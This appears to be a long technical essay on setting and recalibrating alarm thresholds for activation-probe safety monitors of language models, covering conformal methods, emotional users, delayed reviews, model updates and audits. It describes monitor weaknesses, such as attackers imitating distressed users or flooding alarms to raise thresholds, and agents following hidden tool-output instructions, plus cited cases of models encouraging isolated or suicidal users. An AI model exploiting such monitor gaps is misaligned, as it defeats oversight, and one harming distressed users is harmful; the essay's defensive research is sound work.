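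Weights are also harder to choose when the budget is small. In an experiment with artificial data, Farinhas and colleagues multiplied a case's weight by 0.99 for every step of age. Those weights can never add up to more than 99, so with a 1% budget no threshold satisfies the rule, and the monitor could never raise an alarm. A factor of 0.999 raises the limit to 999, but a case then takes about 690 steps to lose half its weight, so the threshold responds slowly to a sudden change.

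The method is most useful as a disciplined way to give recent data more weight. Farinhas and colleagues also weighted cases by their similarity to the new one in a question-answering test. A monitor could measure that similarity using activations, and so compare a conversation about grief mainly with earlier harmless conversations about grief.

### A separate threshold for emotional users

Both methods so far control only an average over all harmless users, which, as *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) points out, can hide a complete failure for a minority group. Group-wise calibration, also called Mondrian conformal prediction, applies the conformal rule within each group. For group g with n_g harmless calibration cases, the threshold is the r_g-th largest score in that group, where

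r_g = ⌊α(n_g + 1)⌋.

If the cases within a group are exchangeable, a harmless case from that group triggers a false alarm with probability at most α. This guarantee doesn't depend on the sizes of the groups, so it still holds when the mix of groups changes.

In the invented example, the thresholds are 2.33 for ordinary users and 3.62 for emotional ones. The table compares them with using a single threshold for everyone, set for either the old mix of users or the new mix.

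| Threshold (all figures invented) | False alarm rate, 5% emotional users | False alarm rate, 50% emotional users | Ordinary users flagged | Emotional users flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.56 for everyone | 1% | 5.4% | 0.5% | 10% | 73% |
| 3.35 for everyone | 0.14% | 1% | 0.04% | 2% | 43% |
| 2.33 for ordinary, 3.62 for emotional | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 80% of those labelled ordinary, 33% of those labelled emotional |

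With a large calibration set, weighted conformal prediction would set the threshold at 3.35. This brings the average false alarm rate back to 1%, but emotional users still face about 50 times the rate of ordinary ones, and the monitor misses more than half of the attacks. Separate thresholds give both groups the same false alarm rate and also catch more attacks, as long as few adversaries receive the emotional label. Adversaries can undermine that condition by imitating distressed users.

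The guarantee applies to the users who receive the label, who may differ from those the provider means to protect. Suppose a classifier recognizes 80% of emotional users, and its mistakes are independent of the monitor's score. The other 20% get the threshold of 2.33, which flags 15% of them, so the false alarm rate for all emotional users is almost 4%. The classifier also has to work during the conversation, since someone who begins with a tax question may mention a divorce ten turns later. It should use the same definition of "emotional" in calibration and in live use, or the two groups of conversations won't be exchangeable.

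Each group also needs enough cases of its own. A random sample of 1,000 harmless conversations would contain about 50 emotional ones, too few for either guarantee at a 1% budget. To expect the 299 that the 95% guarantee requires, the provider would have to sample about 6,000 conversations or search for emotional ones deliberately. If the provider split the group further, such as into bereavement, illness and debt, each new group would need 299 cases. The survey *Conformal Prediction* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) mentions methods for classification problems with many classes and few cases in each, but those methods can't make up for having very little data on a group.

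Group-wise calibration corrects only for changes in the mix of users, not for changes within a group. If a disaster makes emotional users' conversations more intense, their scores may rise, and the threshold of 3.62 will then flag more than 1% of them.

### Moving the threshold after each error

Instead of predicting what will change, a provider can watch its error rate and correct the threshold as it goes. Gibbs and Candès (2021) proposed this in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. The method keeps a level α_t and places the threshold at the score that a fraction α_t of the calibration scores exceed. After each harmless conversation, it updates the level:

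α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise, α is the target and γ is the step size. A false alarm lowers the level and so raises the threshold. A harmless conversation that passes without an alarm does the opposite, by a much smaller amount. With a target of 1%, it takes 99 of them to cancel one false alarm.

Gibbs and Candès prove that, for any sequence of cases whatsoever, the error rate over the first T cases satisfies

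|error rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

With a step of 0.01 and a starting level of 1%, the bound after 10,000 labelled cases is (0.99 + 0.01) / 100, or one percentage point. This is as large as the target false alarm rate, so a monitor that never raises a false alarm would satisfy the bound, as would one that keeps to a 1% rate.

A provider that mainly fears too many false alarms can get more from the same argument. Adding up the updates gives

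error rate = α + (α₁ − α_{T+1}) / (γT).

The level can't fall below −γ, because at any level below zero the monitor raises no alarms and the level climbs again. The error rate can therefore exceed the target by at most (α₁ + γ) / (γT), or 0.02 percentage points here. Nearly all of the one-point margin is for error rates below the target, when the monitor raises too few alarms.

The monitor may raise too few alarms because the updates have switched it off. With a step of 0.01, one false alarm lowers the level from 1% to 0.01%, and a second one soon after lowers it below zero. The monitor then raises no alarms, even for attacks, until 98 more harmless conversations have passed. That takes a few seconds at a million labelled conversations a day, but more than two hours at 1,000 a day. A step of 0.0005 would make the threshold much steadier, since a false alarm would lower the level only from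 1% to about 0.95%. However, the two-sided bound after 10,000 cases would then be almost 20 percentage points.

Gibbs and Candès describe this trade-off between adapting quickly and staying stable. They tested their adaptive method on predicting how much share prices would fluctuate, using a step of 0.005 and a target error rate of 10%. Over windows of 500 trading days, its error rate stayed close to the target, while a fixed method failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. They show results for four shares where the fixed method clearly failed, but report that the adaptive method did well on all 12 they examined. Stock markets are a favourable test, though, because the true value becomes known every day.

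Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, extend the same update from prediction errors to the losses that decisions cause. A control variable λ sets how boldly the system acts, and after each decision

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ε − ℓ_t),

where ℓ_t is the loss, ε the target and η the step size. A provider could let λ control the threshold, or the strength of the intervention, and count an interruption of a distressed user as a larger loss. The average loss stays near the target if some setting of λ is known to be safe within a fixed number of steps. For false alarms there is one, since a high enough threshold never raises any. For a loss that counts both false alarms and missed attacks, there may be none. In a simulation of a robot moving through a crowd, the method avoided collisions only with a large enough step, because a small one adapted too slowly to people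 nearby.

### Bad stretches within a good average

Like the other averages, a long-run error rate can hide the failure of one group. It can also be on target even though the monitor fails everyone for days, and adaptive thresholds can create the conditions for this. If harmless scores are unusually low for a while, the monitor raises few false alarms, so the level gradually rises and the threshold falls. Suppose the level has reached 20% when many distressed users arrive. With a step of 0.01, about 20 of them in a row could receive false alarms before the level returns to zero, and those alarms would barely affect the average over a month.

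*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) therefore also reports the worst error rate over any window of 100 or 250 consecutive cases. A provider should do the same, separately for each group. With a 1% target, however, a window of 100 cases would contain only one false alarm on average, so the provider would need windows of several thousand cases to distinguish a real rise in the error rate from chance. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds for shorter periods, using a method that adjusts to the size of the shift without needing that size in advance. These bounds assume that the error rate changes smoothly with the level, which may not hold when many scores are tied.

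A provider can also combine group-wise and adaptive methods by keeping a separate level for emotional users, so that a quiet period among ordinary users doesn't lower the threshold for everyone. Each level is then adjusted using only its own group's data, which makes labelled cases even scarcer.

### When nobody knows which alarms were false

The adaptive update requires a judgment of whether each alarm was correct, which is rarely available in deployment. A user who is refused may simply leave, and even a careful reviewer often can't tell a novelist from an attacker from the text alone.

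The other three methods are less affected because they don't require knowing which past alarms were mistakes. Reweighting requires only the new mix of conversations. Recency weights and group-wise thresholds require recent harmless cases, which a random sample of traffic can supply because attacks are rare.

Because attacks are rare, the adaptive method can also run without labels. At the threshold of 2.56, the invented monitor raises about 137 false alarms for every correct one, so a provider that treats every alarm as false overcounts false alarms by less than 1%. This error leads to slightly fewer false alarms for harmless users. The method then holds the total alarm rate near 1%. The approximation fails for a second check whose alarms are mostly correct. Attackers could also exploit it by sending a flood of attacks, which would raise the alarm rate and cause the method to raise the threshold.

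Where the provider does need verdicts, the cases that happen to get one are not representative of the rest. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), which covers monitors for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, proves that its guarantee still holds when labels arrive late if the delays are independent of the outcomes. User appeals violate that condition, because people whom the monitor stopped by mistake have more reason to appeal than attackers do. Distressed users may also be less willing than security researchers to argue with a machine, in which case appeals would understate the false alarms that matter most.

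Reviewing alarms at random avoids this bias. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024), a paper on robots that learn from occasional human help, changes the update to

α_{t+1} = α_t + (γ / p_t)(α − err_t) · obs_t,

where obs_t is 1 if someone checks the case and p_t is the probability of a check. Dividing by p_t lets each checked case stand in for the unchecked ones like it. The provider must know this probability, and it must never be zero. A conversation without an alarm can't be a false alarm, so only flagged conversations need a reviewer. In the invented example, checking 5% of the 10,000 or so daily alarms would take about 500 reviews.

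Reviewing only a fraction of alarms makes the adjustment much rougher. At a 5% review rate, each confirmed false alarm counts 20 times. With a step of 0.01, one confirmed false alarm lowers the level from 1% to about −19%, and the monitor stays silent for almost 1,900 conversations. A step one-twentieth the size prevents this but makes the threshold about 20 times slower to respond to a lasting change. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) shows that a method can use prior knowledge about where the threshold should be and still keep a long-run guarantee when some labels never arrive. A provider could take that prior knowledge from its calibration set.

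### Late verdicts and limited reviewers

Delay weakens the guarantee, and how much depends heavily on how the method handles the delay. In the version that El Halabi and Brandt analyse, a delay of τ cases splits the updates into τ separate sequences, each using only every τ-th case. With a step of 0.01, a starting level of 1% and a delay of 100 cases, their bound after 10,000 cases is 100 percentage points, so it guarantees nothing.

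A single threshold that moves whenever a verdict arrives has a far better bound. Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, show that the long-run error is then within

B / (ηT) + (d + 1) / T

of its target, where d is the longest delay and the scores run from 0 to B. For scores between 0 and 1 and the same step, delay and number of cases, this is two percentage points. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) also applies each correction when its label arrives, and drops labels that are too late.

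Even the better bound is weak for a 1% target. If reviews take a day and traffic is steady, the delay term alone is ten percentage points after ten days and takes 1,000 days to fall to a tenth of a point. These are worst cases, and the usual effect of a delay depends on how long conditions last. El Halabi and Brandt compare the delay with the time over which past errors remain informative. In their simulations, the ratio of the two explained performance well when errors drifted gradually but less well when conditions switched abruptly. If a disaster brings in distressed users for two days and reviews take a week, the threshold will rise after most of them have gone.

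Reviewers can also keep only a limited number of cases open at once. Wang and Simeone's method randomly decides which cases to follow and for how long, and gives more weight to the verdicts it receives to make up for the lost ones. They prove that the number of open cases needs to grow only with the logarithm of T/d for the error to shrink at the same rate as in a system that follows every case. This is encouraging for a small review team, but the rate leaves out constants that could matter in practice.

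*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) goes further and assumes that the system gets no feedback on its own decisions. On each case, it either decides or requests the true label. In the paper's safety monitoring example, an activation probe handles most inputs and a person or stronger model handles the rest. The method requests labels at random and uses each one to work out how every possible threshold would have performed on that case.

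Skalse and colleagues tested their method on prompts labelled as safe or as one of 13 kinds of risk. For each prompt, a small language model returned a set of possible labels, which was meant to be small but include the right one. The model had been trained only on plain prompts, and its accuracy fell from 79% on those to 59% on versions rewritten to evade safeguards. They compared their method, which used about 5% of the true labels, with adaptive conformal inference, which used all of them. The adaptive method returned smaller sets at similar reliability, but the gap was modest given how many more labels it used.

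The guarantee is much looser than that result suggests. With 32 candidate thresholds and a million cases, the expected share of cases with a correct set could fall 4.7 percentage points below the chosen level. Reducing this possible shortfall to one point would take about 105 million cases, or more than three months of traffic in the invented example. The proof also assumes that the system's decisions don't affect later cases, but real attackers react to those decisions.

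*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) deals with one-sided feedback, in which the true label is revealed only if the predicted set contains it. Earlier methods for this setting assumed independent cases from a fixed distribution, while this one allows the data to change arbitrarily. A monitor's feedback is similarly one-sided if reviewers see only flagged conversations. They can find false alarms but not missed attacks, so a provider that also wants to adapt to new attacks has to review some unflagged conversations.

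A stronger model could supply verdicts faster than people can. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026) passes some conversations from an activation probe to a larger language model and guarantees a limit on how many it passes. But it picks the conversations most likely to benefit from a second opinion, so they aren't a random sample. The language model's verdicts can also be wrong. In the experiments, the weaker of the two language models often did worse than the probe. An adaptive threshold trained on such verdicts would control how often the probe and the language model disagree, which may differ from the rate of false alarms.

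A provider with heavy traffic can avoid much of this difficulty by recalibrating often. In the invented example, a random sample of 10,000 conversations a day would contain about 500 from emotional users and, on average, one attack. This sample is large enough to set a new threshold for each group every day with 95% confidence, without anyone having to judge whether alarms were correct. The thresholds would still lag a sudden change by up to a day, and they would depend on a classifier that can recognize emotional users. An adaptive update is more useful to a provider with too little traffic for daily recalibration, but that provider will also wait longest for the long-run guarantee to become meaningful.

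## Whether a threshold holds for emotional users and live traffic

A provider launching a monitor has no past alarms to learn from, and often no conversations from the users it most wants to protect. It may have only curated prompts, simulated chats or scores from an older model. Gao argues that a threshold without enough supporting evidence should raise no alarms at all. A false alarm rate is specific to the users and model it was measured on. When researchers changed either one in 2026, thresholds often missed their targets by a factor of two or more. An untested threshold is riskiest for emotional users, who can score as high as attackers.

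### How far emotional conversations drift

The main evidence that distress can raise a monitor's score comes from an experiment by Lu and colleagues. They studied four kinds of conversation: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI. For each kind, they wrote five user characters, and a language model generated 20 topics per character. Another language model then played the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. They tested Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, with Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as the simulated users, and people checked that the transcripts sounded natural.

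At each turn, the researchers averaged the model's activations over all conversations of the same kind and projected the average onto the Assistant Axis. The models drifted slightly during coding and writing help but stayed within the assistant's usual range. They drifted much further in therapy-like and philosophical conversations, regardless of which model was answering or playing the user.

The user's latest message accounted for most of the variation in where the model's replies fell on the axis. Lu and colleagues used embeddings of about 15,000 user messages to predict the position of the model's next reply, and these explained 53% to 77% of the variance. They explained only 10% of the variance in how far the model moved from its previous reply. Messages that disclosed vulnerability, such as one about hands shaking during a pottery class, tended to come before replies far from the assistant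 persona. Requests for checklists or technical explanations tended to come before replies close to it. A distressed user's score can thus jump at the first disclosure and fall again when the conversation turns to something practical.

A second experiment tested whether drift makes harmful answers more likely. The researchers asked each model to play one of 275 roles while answering one of ten unrelated questions, and then made one of 440 harmful requests. The further the first reply was from the assistant persona, the more often the second was harmful. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, so drift accounted for 15% to 27% of the variance in the rate of harmful answers. An angel and a demon, for example, are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Harmful answers very rarely followed replies close to the assistant persona, so low drift is a more reliable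 sign of safety than high drift is of danger. Every opening turn assigned the model a role, so drift caused by a user's distress may carry a different risk.

Neither experiment gives a false alarm rate. The drift curves are averages over many conversations, whereas false alarms depend on the highest scores. Lu and colleagues also did not choose an alarm threshold. They acknowledge that simulated users may not behave like real people and recommend repeating the experiment with human participants. The invented example assumes that the mean scores of emotional and ordinary users differ by 1.29, which these results make plausible but cannot confirm.

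### When an alarm on a distressed user is false

An alarm on an emotional user is false by definition if the monitor is meant to detect the user's intent, but it can be correct if the monitor is meant to detect the model's conduct, even though the user has done nothing wrong.

Several of the case studies by Lu and colleagues fit the second description. In one, a simulated user told Qwen about a traumatic experience they were afraid to share with anyone else. As the model drifted, it promised to stay with the user forever, supported their plan to withdraw from other people and missed a possible allusion to suicide. In another, Llama answered cautiously at first, later claimed a special bond with the user and finally endorsed their wish to leave the world behind. Qwen also encouraged a user's belief that they were uncovering a new kind of mind, even after the user mentioned that their family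 was worried. An alarm would have been useful in any of these conversations, but the researchers chose them as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often drift with a distressed user ends this way.

The choice of target can change what a threshold means. Suppose that in the invented example, the model's replies turn harmful in 1,000 of the 50,000 daily emotional conversations, and that these 1,000 have the highest scores in the group.

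| Alarms on emotional users (all figures invented) | Threshold 2.33 | Threshold 3.62 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations flagged | 7,500 | 500 |
| False alarms if the target is the user's intent | 7,500 | 500 |
| False alarms if the target is the model's conduct | 6,500 | 0 |
| Conversations with harmful replies that the monitor misses | 0 | 500 |

The threshold of 3.62 was meant to protect emotional users from false alarms. When it is used to monitor the model's conduct, half of the users whom the model is harming get no help.

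Calibration also becomes harder. Attacks are so rare that a random sample of traffic can stand in for harmless conversations, but harmful replies to emotional users may be more common. In this example they occur in 2% of the group's conversations, twice the allowed false alarm rate. If the provider leaves them in the calibration set, the 1% rule places the threshold in the middle of the scores of the conversations the monitor should catch. Someone has to read the calibration conversations and remove those where the model behaved badly.

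The intervention should also match what the monitor is meant to detect. Refusing to continue makes sense when the user is trying to cause harm. When the model is at fault, refusing cuts off a distressed person because of the model's mistake. Activation capping or a second model that checks the reply could correct the mistake instead. Lu and colleagues leave open how best to respond to a user at risk.

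A monitor could instead look for users who need help. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) explains why this is difficult when children reveal harm to chatbots. Children routinely say things like "my dad yelled at me", so a classifier sensitive enough to catch real disclosures would also flag thousands of ordinary complaints. Even a correct alarm can make matters worse. All the classifiers that the paper audits produce flags for blocking, filtering or refusing, which would silence a child who has just confided in the chatbot. Notifying a parent is risky if the parent is the source of the harm. The provider therefore needs a suitable response before it can tell whether more alarms would help.

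### From curated prompts to real users

Even when everyone agrees on which alarms are false, a threshold can fail because real users write differently from the people who wrote the calibration prompts. This happened to the thresholds that Tehabsim and colleagues set in November 2026 with a 5% target. Using four language models, the researchers calibrated on 200 curated Dolly prompts and tested on 500 harmless messages from ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

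The MTK detector, which compares a prompt's activations at each layer with those for known harmless and harmful prompts, flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of the real users' prompts. A plain linear probe flagged 12.4% to 19.8%. Calibrating on only 200 prompts introduces some error, but the researchers calculate that chance alone would rarely raise the measured rate above about 9%.

They also tested other explanations. Calibrating MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat gave lower false alarm rates than calibrating it on Dolly, so the size of the calibration set wasn't the cause. On WildChat, another collection of real conversations, 19 of 20 combinations of detector and language model exceeded the 5% target. Removing prompts with obvious signs of an attack made little difference. Thresholds transferred better between the two collections of real messages than from Dolly to either one, though imperfectly.

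The threshold was too low partly because the researchers had also used other Dolly prompts as harmless examples when building MTK and the linear probe, so both gave Dolly prompts unusually low scores. A provider can avoid this by training and calibrating on different sources, but that would not be enough. Two detectors that were not built with Dolly prompts as harmless examples also exceeded the target on ToxicChat with all four language models.

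Recalibrating on real users' prompts lowered the linear probe's false alarm rate to between 2.8% and about 5%. The detection rate also fell, because it had partly depended on the excess false alarms.

| Language model that the linear probe reads | False alarms on real users, threshold from Dolly | Attacks detected, threshold from Dolly | Attacks detected, threshold from real users |
|---|---|---|---|
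| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95% | 71% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88% | 68% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 77% | 51% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 77% | 40% |

The detection rates are averages over twelve kinds of attack, some of which the probe almost always missed. With a stricter target of 1% false alarms, the average fell to between 19% and 42%. Anyone judging the probe by its performance at the Dolly threshold would have overestimated both its safety for users and its ability to stop attacks.

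Stricter targets may also be less reliable. If the probe's scores follow a normal distribution, a rise in the false alarm rate from 5% to between 12.4% and 19.8% corresponds to an upward shift in scores of 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations. The same shift would raise a 1% false alarm rate to between 3.3% and 6.3%. The error would be smaller in percentage points but larger relative to the target, because the tail of a normal curve shrinks by a greater proportion with each step away from the mean. A provider that tests at 5% and deploys at 1% could therefore underestimate how many times higher than its target the false alarm rate will be.

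The real users in ToxicChat and WildChat presumably include some people in distress, but Tehabsim and colleagues do not report false alarms for them separately. A threshold recalibrated on either dataset would control the average false-alarm rate but could still leave emotional users with a much higher one.

### After a model update

A threshold can also stop working for the same users after a model update. In the worst case Shire and Kim found, the rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% after one Mistral update, although the AUROC barely changed.

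That case is more extreme than most providers should expect. It came from a first round of tests in which most updates turned a base model, trained only to continue text, into one that follows instructions. A chat service would normally train its probe on the instruction-following version. In that round, the false alarm rate at least doubled in eight of nine comparisons. A second round included eight updates between instruction-trained versions. The rate stayed within a factor of two in six of those, more than doubled in one and fell to about a twentieth of its earlier level in the last.

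Across both rounds, the false alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons with a 1% target, but in only 5 of 18 with a 5% target. The largest increase was about fifteenfold at 1% and about fivefold at 5%. This agrees with the normal calculation above, but Shire and Kim caution against treating a looser target as generally safer, because another of their tests detected damage in more models at 5% than at 1%.

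Their most relevant result for emotional users comes from XSTest, which includes 250 harmless prompts written to resemble dangerous ones. The table compares the change in the false alarm rate on these prompts with the change on ordinary test prompts. A figure of 2 means the rate doubled.

| Update between instruction-trained versions | Change on ordinary harmless prompts | Change on harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones |
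|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | 2.3 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2-7B to Qwen2.5-7B | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Four later training steps of OLMo-2 and Tulu 3 | 0.8 to 1.1 | 1.0 to 1.1 |

After the Qwen and Phi updates, the overall false alarm rate was almost unchanged, but harmless XSTest prompts that resembled dangerous ones set off more than twice as many alarms. (The Qwen and Llama updates also changed the default instructions around each prompt, which may have contributed.) A provider checking only the overall rate would have missed the increase. Emotional users, like these prompts, are harmless and already score close to the threshold, although XSTest prompts aren't emotional conversations. A provider should therefore repeat its test on emotional users after every update, even if the overall rate looks fine.

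Updates meant to make a model safer may need the most care. Shire and Kim fine-tuned one Mistral model on general instructions and, separately, on safety data from PKU-SafeRLHF, using the same amount of training. After 25 steps, the highest false alarm rate at any layer was 1.6 times the target with the general data and 21 times with the safety data. They trained each version only once, so the exact ratio is uncertain. A provider could train its model to respond better to people in distress and unknowingly make its monitor more likely to interrupt them.

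### Resetting the threshold on stored prompts

The repair is simple for single prompts. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through each updated model and reset the threshold from the new scores, without new labels or retraining the probe. In all nine comparisons of the first round, this brought the average false alarm rate back to between 0.98% and 1.02%. Detection after the reset depends on how well the old probe works on the new model. In the worst case, detection had jumped from 40% to 79% along with the false alarms, and the reset lowered it to 35%.

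Shire and Kim also propose a check for whether an update has damaged the threshold T. It compares the share of a normal distribution above T before and after the update:

G = Q((T − μ₁) / σ₁) / Q((T − μ₀) / σ₀),

where Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z, μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the stored prompts' old scores, and μ₁ and σ₁ are those of their new scores. Suppose an update in the invented example moved ordinary users' mean from 0 to 0.3 and their standard deviation from 1 to 1.1. At the threshold of 2.33, the estimated false alarm rate would rise from 1% to about 3.3%, so G would be about 3.3.

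The check raises a warning when G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. Over many layers of the models in the first round, it caught 92% of the cases in which the false alarm rate had at least doubled or halved, and cleared 90% of the others. A check based on AUROC caught 2% of those cases. Counting how many stored prompts crossed the old threshold did about as well as the normal formula, catching 94% and clearing 89%. Both the formula and the count require the provider to rescore the prompts, so it might as well reset the threshold after every update without first checking whether it needs to.

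Rescoring whole conversations is harder. A monitor on the Assistant Axis scores the model's own replies, and a new model would have replied differently. The provider can replay the user's messages to the new model, but a real user might have reacted differently to its answers. Lu and colleagues replayed conversations this way to test activation capping and found that capping did not dramatically disrupt them. That is encouraging, though they replayed only a few. If the model's manner changes a lot, fresh conversations would be a safer basis for the threshold than replayed ones.

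### Gao's audit of four monitors

Good benchmark results can hide several failures. In an October 2026 audit, Gao distinguishes having too few calibration cases to certify a threshold from having scores that overlap too much for a valid threshold to catch many harmful cases. A threshold may also fail to transfer because the new cases differ from the calibration set. More calibration data solves the shortage, but it doesn't reduce the overlap or make the old cases resemble the new ones.

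Gao tested monitors in four settings, fixing every threshold before looking at the test results. The first two tasks were recognising high-stakes requests, using data from McKenzie and colleagues, and predicting whether a model would refuse a request. The other two involved software agents. In the AgentDojo benchmark, the task was to predict whether an agent would follow instructions that an attacker had hidden in a tool's output. In ST-WebAgentBench, it was to predict whether an agent operating business software would fail its task. The table gives results for Gao's main activation monitor in each setting.

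| Setting | Harmless calibration cases | False alarms / detection, 5% budget | False alarms / detection, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 69 | 1.0% / 50% | 2.0% / 65% |
| Refusals | 372 | 1.8% / 72% | 8.7% / 78% |
| Agents facing hidden instructions | 100 | 0% / 5% | 18.7% / 53% |
| Agents operating business software | 23 | No valid threshold | No valid threshold |

The thresholds for high-stakes requests and refusals kept false alarms within budget. Gao found that 207 of the 969 requests in the refusal test also appeared in the training data, which could have made the test too easy. But the monitor did almost as well on the 762 new requests, with 1.8% false alarms and 71% detection at the 5% budget. So a threshold can transfer when the new cases resemble the old ones. Both monitors were limited by their detection rates, which stayed below the 80% that Gao had required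 in advance. That requirement is a judgment about usefulness, and a provider with a good second check might accept less.

Transfer failed most clearly in the hidden-instruction setting. At the 10% budget, the activation monitor flagged about twice the 8.9% that its calibration data supported. A text-only monitor and one that combined text with activations each flagged 20.0%. Since the text-only monitor did no better, the cause was probably the test cases rather than the probe. Gao had used different user tasks for calibration and testing, as would happen when an agent is given new tasks.

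This failure also depends on how false alarms are counted. Gao let the agent attempt each task ten times and counted a false alarm if any safe attempt crossed the threshold. When Gao counted only the first attempt and recalibrated, the combined monitor flagged 11.8% of harmless cases against a 10% false-alarm budget. With only 34 cases, chance could easily explain the excess. A provider has to test the alarm policy it will use, including how many times an agent or user may retry.

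The false-alarm rate differed between groups here as well. At the 5% budget, the text-only monitor flagged 2.7% of harmless cases overall, but 14.3% of those in tasks that used the messaging program Slack. Both of its false alarms were in Slack tasks, and two alarms are too few to estimate the rate for those tasks precisely.

In the business-software setting, the monitor raised no alarms because there were too few calibration cases, even though its AUROC was 0.874. None of the four monitors earned Gao's highest rating, which requires an alarm policy to stay within its false alarm budget and detect enough harmful cases on adequate test data. Gao picked the settings as case studies, so these results don't show that activation monitors generally fail. Adding activations to the text did clearly improve detection of high-stakes requests and refusals at the 5% budget.

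### The missing test on emotional users

No published study appears to have measured how often an activation probe raises false alarms in real conversations with emotional users, so the available evidence is indirect.

McKenzie and colleagues tested their high-stakes probe on 540 texts from a mental-health dataset that they had kept out of training. It did worse than nearly all the language-model classifiers they compared it with, and they do not know why. That is a warning sign, but their probe was meant to detect high-stakes conversations, so it can be right to flag a message from someone in crisis that would be a false alarm for a misuse monitor. They also removed texts whose stakes were ambiguous, which would be the hardest for a monitor to classify.

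Single words can mislead the probe too. It classed a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, and changed its answer when the researchers removed the word "emergency". People in distress often use alarming words when no one is in danger. Better training data may help. McKenzie and colleagues included dramatic complaints about trivial matters, such as where to have dinner, among their low-stakes examples. They also found that adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would run noticeably improved its performance. A provider could try adding labelled examples of harmless emotional conversations before raising the threshold.

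Studies of emotional-support services involve real users but don't use activation probes. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) examined 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot, with a language-model judge and a separate safety classifier. Clinicians reviewed a random sample of 600 conversations, without seeing the systems' decisions, to estimate how much risk the systems missed. When such a review finds no missed cases, the true rate is below about 3 divided by the sample size with 95% confidence, or 0.5% for 600 conversations. The same method would work for false alarms, but the study's bounds are for missed risk.

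*SLIP & ETHICS* (2026) describes an emotional companion that chooses between no intervention, a soft one and a hard one. In 36 analyses with this feature on, it chose a soft intervention four times and never a hard one, which the paper takes as a sign that it avoids overreacting. The data are far too limited to support that. All 68 analyses in the evaluation came from 10 users, and even if none of 10 independent users had received a false alarm, the true rate per user could still be as high as 26%. A low number of alarms is also hard to interpret unless someone has checked which users needed help.

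### Testing a threshold before using it

A large provider could make the missing measurement without much difficulty by running the monitor silently on live conversations and recording which ones would have set off an alarm. If the target is misuse, nearly all alarms on emotional users will be false, so the provider only has to count them. If the target is the model's conduct, someone has to read the flagged conversations, but at an alarm rate near 1%, a test of 2,500 conversations would flag about 25.

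A small test can reject a monitor that meets its false alarm limit. With 299 independent conversations from emotional users, a provider can be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is below 1% only if there are no alarms at all. A monitor with a true rate of 0.5% would pass that test 22% of the time. With 2,500 conversations, the provider can allow up to 16 alarms, and the same monitor would pass 87% of the time. The test conversations must come from different users and be separate from those used to set the threshold.

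In the invented example, 2,500 emotional conversations arrive in little more than an hour. A service with 1,000 conversations a day and the same share of emotional users would need 50 days to collect that many, and its monitor would stop no attacks while it ran silently. During each day of testing, even the large provider in the example would let through about 80 attacks that a threshold of 2.33 would have caught.

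This is a good reason to reject a strict version of Gao's rule. An untested threshold should not trigger refusals or account closures, but it can send conversations to a second check that users never notice. McKenzie and colleagues similarly consider their own probe's detection rate at 1% false alarms too low for a monitor that acts on users directly, but suggest that the probe could work as a first filter with a false alarm rate of 20% to 40%. A provider can start this way, measure the false alarm rate for emotional users, and allow the monitor to interrupt them only after it passes the test.

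Keeping conversations for later tests also raises privacy problems. A silent run needs to save only each score and a group label, but resetting the threshold after a model update requires the text itself. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* notes that inspecting children's disclosures conflicts with privacy laws in the United States and Europe, and many adults would also object to a company storing what they wrote in a crisis. The provider could ask for consent, as *Beyond Simulations* did, but users who agree may differ from those who don't. Comparing the volunteers' scores with everyone's scores from the silent run would at least show whether the volunteers are unrepresentative.

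## What the guarantee covers when users are adversaries

Harmless users have no reason to change how they write once a monitor is running, but attackers do. A guarantee calibrated on past cases is therefore much more reliable for false alarms than for missed attacks.

### Two guarantees and who can break them

Write S for the score of a new conversation. The conformal rule guarantees that

Pr(S > t, given a harmless conversation) ≤ α,

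where t is the conformal threshold from n harmless calibration conversations. The new harmless conversation has to be exchangeable with those n, but attack scores play no part, so a new kind of attack can't break this guarantee.

The same argument in reverse limits misses. The provider collects m labelled attacks, takes u as the k-th lowest of their scores, with k = ⌊β(m + 1)⌋, and raises an alarm at u or above. Then

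Pr(S < u, given an attack) ≤ β.

With 99 labelled attacks and a 20% limit on misses, the threshold u is the 20th-lowest score, and a new attack has at most a 20 in 100 chance of scoring below it. This holds only if the new attack is exchangeable with the 99 old ones.

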